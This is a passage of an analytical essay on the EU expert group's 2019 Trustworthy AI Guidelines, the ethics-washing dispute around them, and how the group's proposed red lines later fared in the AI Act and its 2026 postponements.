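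The evidence for the threat is the netzpolitik.org report, which contains no response from Dignum or Floridi. Smuha does not mention the threat. She does confirm, in agreement with the critics, that members' opinions on artificial general intelligence often did not divide by industry, academia and civil society.

It is therefore hard to describe the whole dispute as industry against ethicists. Floridi had received funding from Google, but a philosopher can find superintelligence a distraction without any company's encouragement, and Klöver and Fanta do not suggest that industry was behind the objection. If the reports are right, both company representatives and academics threatened to walk out, and the threats worked each time because the Commission needed a text that everyone would sign.

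Metzinger had allies on this question. The members included Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of CSER, a Cambridge research centre on risks to humanity's survival, and two of the centre's researchers advised the group. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, helped Metzinger from outside. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, recalled that he and Metzinger worked together on some passages towards the end of the drafting, but none of this work made it into the final version. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his verdict that the group had destroyed the real substance "at the level of long-term risks, concrete applications, and case studies". Häggström does not say which passages he worked on or who rejected them, but his account confirms that Metzinger was still trying to change the text in the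 final stage, months after the red lines had gone.

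## Was it ethics-washing, and what did later law do?

At a European Parliament seminar three weeks before the Guidelines came out, Metzinger (2019) accused industry of "ethics-washing", which he defined as organising ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation, deter politicians from it, or replace it. He thought this explained why industry had put so much effort into a voluntary text. The term had already appeared in the subtitle of Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, an essay in a 2018 book on profiling.

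In his April article for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, which Häggström quotes, Metzinger wrote that industry cultivated such debates to buy time and distract the public. He told Klöver and Fanta that politicians sometimes did the same. His main example outside the expert group was a new AI ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich, which Facebook had funded with $7.5 million. The centre's head, Christoph Lütge, told Times Higher Education that it had no obligation towards Facebook and that, even if one questions a company's motives, "what counts for ethics is the outcome".

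Metzinger, however, defines ethics-washing by motive. A company that promotes voluntary guidelines to stall a law is ethics-washing even if the law arrives on time, but a sincere expert group that happens to slow a law down is not. Later events therefore cannot prove or refute the charge, though they can show whether any such strategy worked. If it did, binding rules should have been late, weak or absent.

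### "Conceptual nonsense", but the best in the world

In extracts on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site, Metzinger also attacks the idea behind the Guidelines. He calls "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argues that if an untrustworthy company or government gets good, robust AI, it will behave unethically more effectively. He concludes that the phrase is really about developing future markets, with ethics as decoration for an investment strategy.

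The objection to the word "trustworthy" is the weaker part of this criticism. The group had defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and one can ask whether a system meets those conditions without believing that machines deserve trust. The point about misuse is stronger, since a developer can follow the Guidelines and then sell the product to a government that abuses it. Metzinger later became friendlier to the idea. In a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre, he called the basic European idea exactly right and said that ethically trustworthy technology could be Europe's selling point.

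He had praised parts of the Guidelines from the start. He thought their grounding in European values was excellent and their ethical principles at least acceptable, and he wrote that the United States and China had nothing comparable. His praise doesn't contradict the charge, because a good document can delay a law at least as well as a bad one.

Metzinger's slides called for binding, enforceable rules with full democratic legitimacy, but his concrete proposal was to spend 12.5 per cent of the investment on a European ethics hub and a network across universities, which would continue the debate. He represented the European University Association in the group, so the association's members stood to benefit. Moving the debate to universities would have made it more independent of industry but would not have produced a law any sooner.

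### The replies

In May 2019, Floridi answered critics who found the Guidelines weak because nobody enforced them and unhelpful because they were too general. He cited Metzinger's article among others. He agreed that AI needs both law and ethics. Ethics, he argued, can help shape new laws, for example on facial recognition, and can guide people where no law exists yet. It can also set a higher standard than the law. A hospital might legally be able to leave a medical decision entirely to an algorithm, but there may still be ethical reasons not to.

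Floridi answered the complaint that the Guidelines were one more list among many by saying that Europe needed them because there were so many lists. He counted more than 70 existing sets of AI principles, and companies could pick whichever one best justified what they were already doing. The Guidelines gave everyone a benchmark because they were the closest thing in the EU to an authoritative standard. But a benchmark restrains a company only if someone measures the company against it, and in 2019 nobody had to. Floridi also warned that regulation can be premature or stifle valuable innovation. That may be true, but a company that wanted to delay a law would make the same argument.

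His prediction that the Guidelines would inform legislation was easier to check, and Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, found that it was coming true. Few sets of AI principles had led to traceable policy changes, but the Guidelines were an exception because the Commission had based its planned duties for high-risk AI on their seven requirements. Stix wrote before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so her evidence is about its early plans. The final Act supports her finding, since one of its recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose) refers to the Guidelines and goes through the seven requirements.

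The Guidelines could have influenced later law and still have been shaped by industry. Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, call them the political forerunner of the EU's AI laws. They argue that the vagueness of "trustworthy AI" was useful because lawyers, ethicists and companies could all support the phrase while meaning different things by it. They also conclude from a close reading that the Guidelines put industry's demands above ethical ones. A close reading can show whose priorities the wording favours, but not who put them there or why.

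### From advice to legislation

The Recommendations, the group's next document, are some evidence against the simplest version of the ethics-washing charge. In the 48-page final draft that Politico obtained in June 2019, the experts wanted policymakers to ban "AI-enabled mass-scale scoring of individuals" and to set very clear and strict rules for surveillance technology, according to EM360Tech. They also advised lawmakers to focus on the greatest risks and avoid "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation".

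Two months after publishing Guidelines without red lines, the group was ready to ask for a ban on mass scoring. A group that existed only to prevent legislation would hardly have done this. The warning against prescriptive rules shows that industry's concerns remained, but people can be wary of such rules and still want some things banned.

The legal scholar Michael Veale criticised the final version in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020) for how the group had framed the problems and whose expertise it had drawn on. He also thought the group had failed to acknowledge key issues of power and infrastructure in the information economy. If he is right, counting bans is too narrow a test, because legislators could adopt everything the group recommended and still leave the companies that control the data and the computers in largely the same position.

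By then the Commission had a new president, Ursula von der Leyen, who had said she wanted to regulate AI. Her Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out options before a legislative proposal, on 19 February 2020. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh reviewed it two months later in an article that Tagesspiegel Background published in English as *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. They thought the White Paper's best idea was to check AI systems before companies could sell them in Europe. But the Commission wanted these checks only in high-risk sectors, and the two philosophers feared that companies would bring in harmful products through sectors it had not marked as risky.

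They were also angry about how the Commission had treated the group. The Commission had not waited for the experts' final results or asked for their direct input, and members learned about the White Paper from the press. It ignored their proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, and it left out autonomous weapons, although the European Parliament had voted 566 to 47 in 2018 for talks on an international ban. They concluded that the group's ethicists had indeed been a fig leaf.

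A year earlier, Metzinger had warned that ethics would replace law. Now that the Commission was planning a law, he and Coeckelbergh complained that ethics had vanished from it. Both complaints could be fair, but the White Paper is poor evidence that ethical debate had replaced regulation.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans those in the top tier, sets strict duties for high-risk systems, and sets transparency duties for the tier below. It also partly addressed the objection about sectors. The high-risk examples on the Commission's *AI Act* overview page are mostly particular uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.

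### The four red lines in the AI Act

Metzinger wrote in April 2019 that, realistically, only the next Commission could draw convincing red lines for AI. It did draw some, but the four that he and Bergmann had proposed fared very differently.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Ban on social scoring; credit scoring is high-risk | Ban in force since February 2025; high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
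| Automated identification through facial recognition | Ban on real-time use by police in public spaces, with exceptions; other remote identification is high-risk | Ban in force since February 2025; high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| AI systems in disguise | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | In force since August 2026 |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the Act | No rule under the Act |

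Citizen scoring came closest to a true red line. The Act's ban covers companies as well as governments, so it is broader than the sentence against government scoring in the group's December 2018 draft. But it prohibits scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits only if the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from. A city would break the ban if it refused someone a housing benefit because of rude posts online, but the ban would not normally stop a bank from using a customer's repayment history to decide on a loan.

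The ban on facial identification is much narrower than the one Metzinger described. It covers only real-time identification by police in places open to the public. Police may still use the technology there to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious cases. They need a national law that allows it and, except in emergencies, prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The Act allows searching recorded footage for a face but classes it as a high-risk use. It separately bans companies and authorities from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.

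Legislators responded to covert AI by requiring disclosure. Companies must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), an article on a trade news site. Disclosure is formally a weaker measure than a ban, because the product stays legal, but it addresses most of what was wrong with hiding the machine. The separate ban on harmful manipulation may also apply where a system deceives people in ways that cause serious harm.

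The AI Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because Article 2(3) exempts AI systems developed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so a weapons ban in the Act was unlikely whatever the expert group had written. The group's ethical guidance had no such limit, because it was not law. Of the four deletions, the one on autonomous weapons probably mattered most, because nothing in the AI Act later made up for it.

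Legislators also banned practices that were not among these four, including emotion recognition at work and in schools. Some bans do match Metzinger and Bergmann's list, but that does not show that legislators got the idea from them, since other people were also campaigning against facial recognition and social scoring.

### What applies now

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

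Legislators explained that the technical standards companies need to comply were late, as were the national authorities that should supervise those companies. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

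The delay increases the number of products that can be sold without meeting the AI Act's requirements. The Guidelines' questions were optional for staff at the company that sells software to rank job applicants, but under the Act the company will have to meet binding requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. However, if it first sells the software in the EU before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Public authorities have to bring systems like this into line by August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline.

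Industry representatives reportedly fought to keep red lines out of the voluntary guidelines, but binding counterparts to those red lines are now in force, at least in part. Oddly, the duties that grew out of the seven requirements, which all 52 members were willing to sign, do not yet apply to high-risk systems.

The Omnibus also amended the AI Act to ban systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers systems meant for this purpose, as well as systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to do it if the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. A general image generator with good safeguards therefore stays legal, which shows that legislators can write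 a red line without banning useful systems.

In late November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Omnibus changed little of substance. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she writes that Brussels merely gave itself more time. Metzinger had said the same of industry in 2019, but Raposo has the opposite concern, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

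### Delay or preparation?

If the ethics debate was meant to prevent binding rules, it failed. It is much harder to say whether the debate delayed them. Almost six years passed between the Guidelines and the first bans, but most of that time was spent preparing, negotiating and phasing in the law, which would have taken time whenever it began.

The clearest evidence of delay is the pause in the group's talks on legislation. Klöver and Fanta reported that the pause was still going on when the Guidelines came out, about five months after it began. But the group was delaying its advice, not a bill, and it delivered that advice in June 2019. The Omnibus has since postponed the main high-risk duties by 16 months, for reasons unrelated to ethical debate.

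The order of events fits both the view that the expert group delayed the law and the view that it helped. Without the group, the Commission might have proposed a law in 2019, in which case the ethics phase delayed it by up to two years. Or the Commission might have lacked an agreed list of requirements to start from, and taken longer or written a worse law. Von der Leyen's arrival complicates both accounts, because a new president who wanted to regulate AI could be enough to explain the timing. But Stix believes the Guidelines influenced von der Leyen's agenda, so her arrival may not be a fully separate cause.

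Both accounts could be partly true. Some companies may have supported voluntary guidelines hoping to avoid a law, but helped prepare one by negotiating the seven requirements. Commission papers from 2018 would be better evidence than the dates, particularly if they showed that officials had started work on a law and set it aside to wait for the group. Establishing the motive in Metzinger's definition would also require knowing what the companies told each other.
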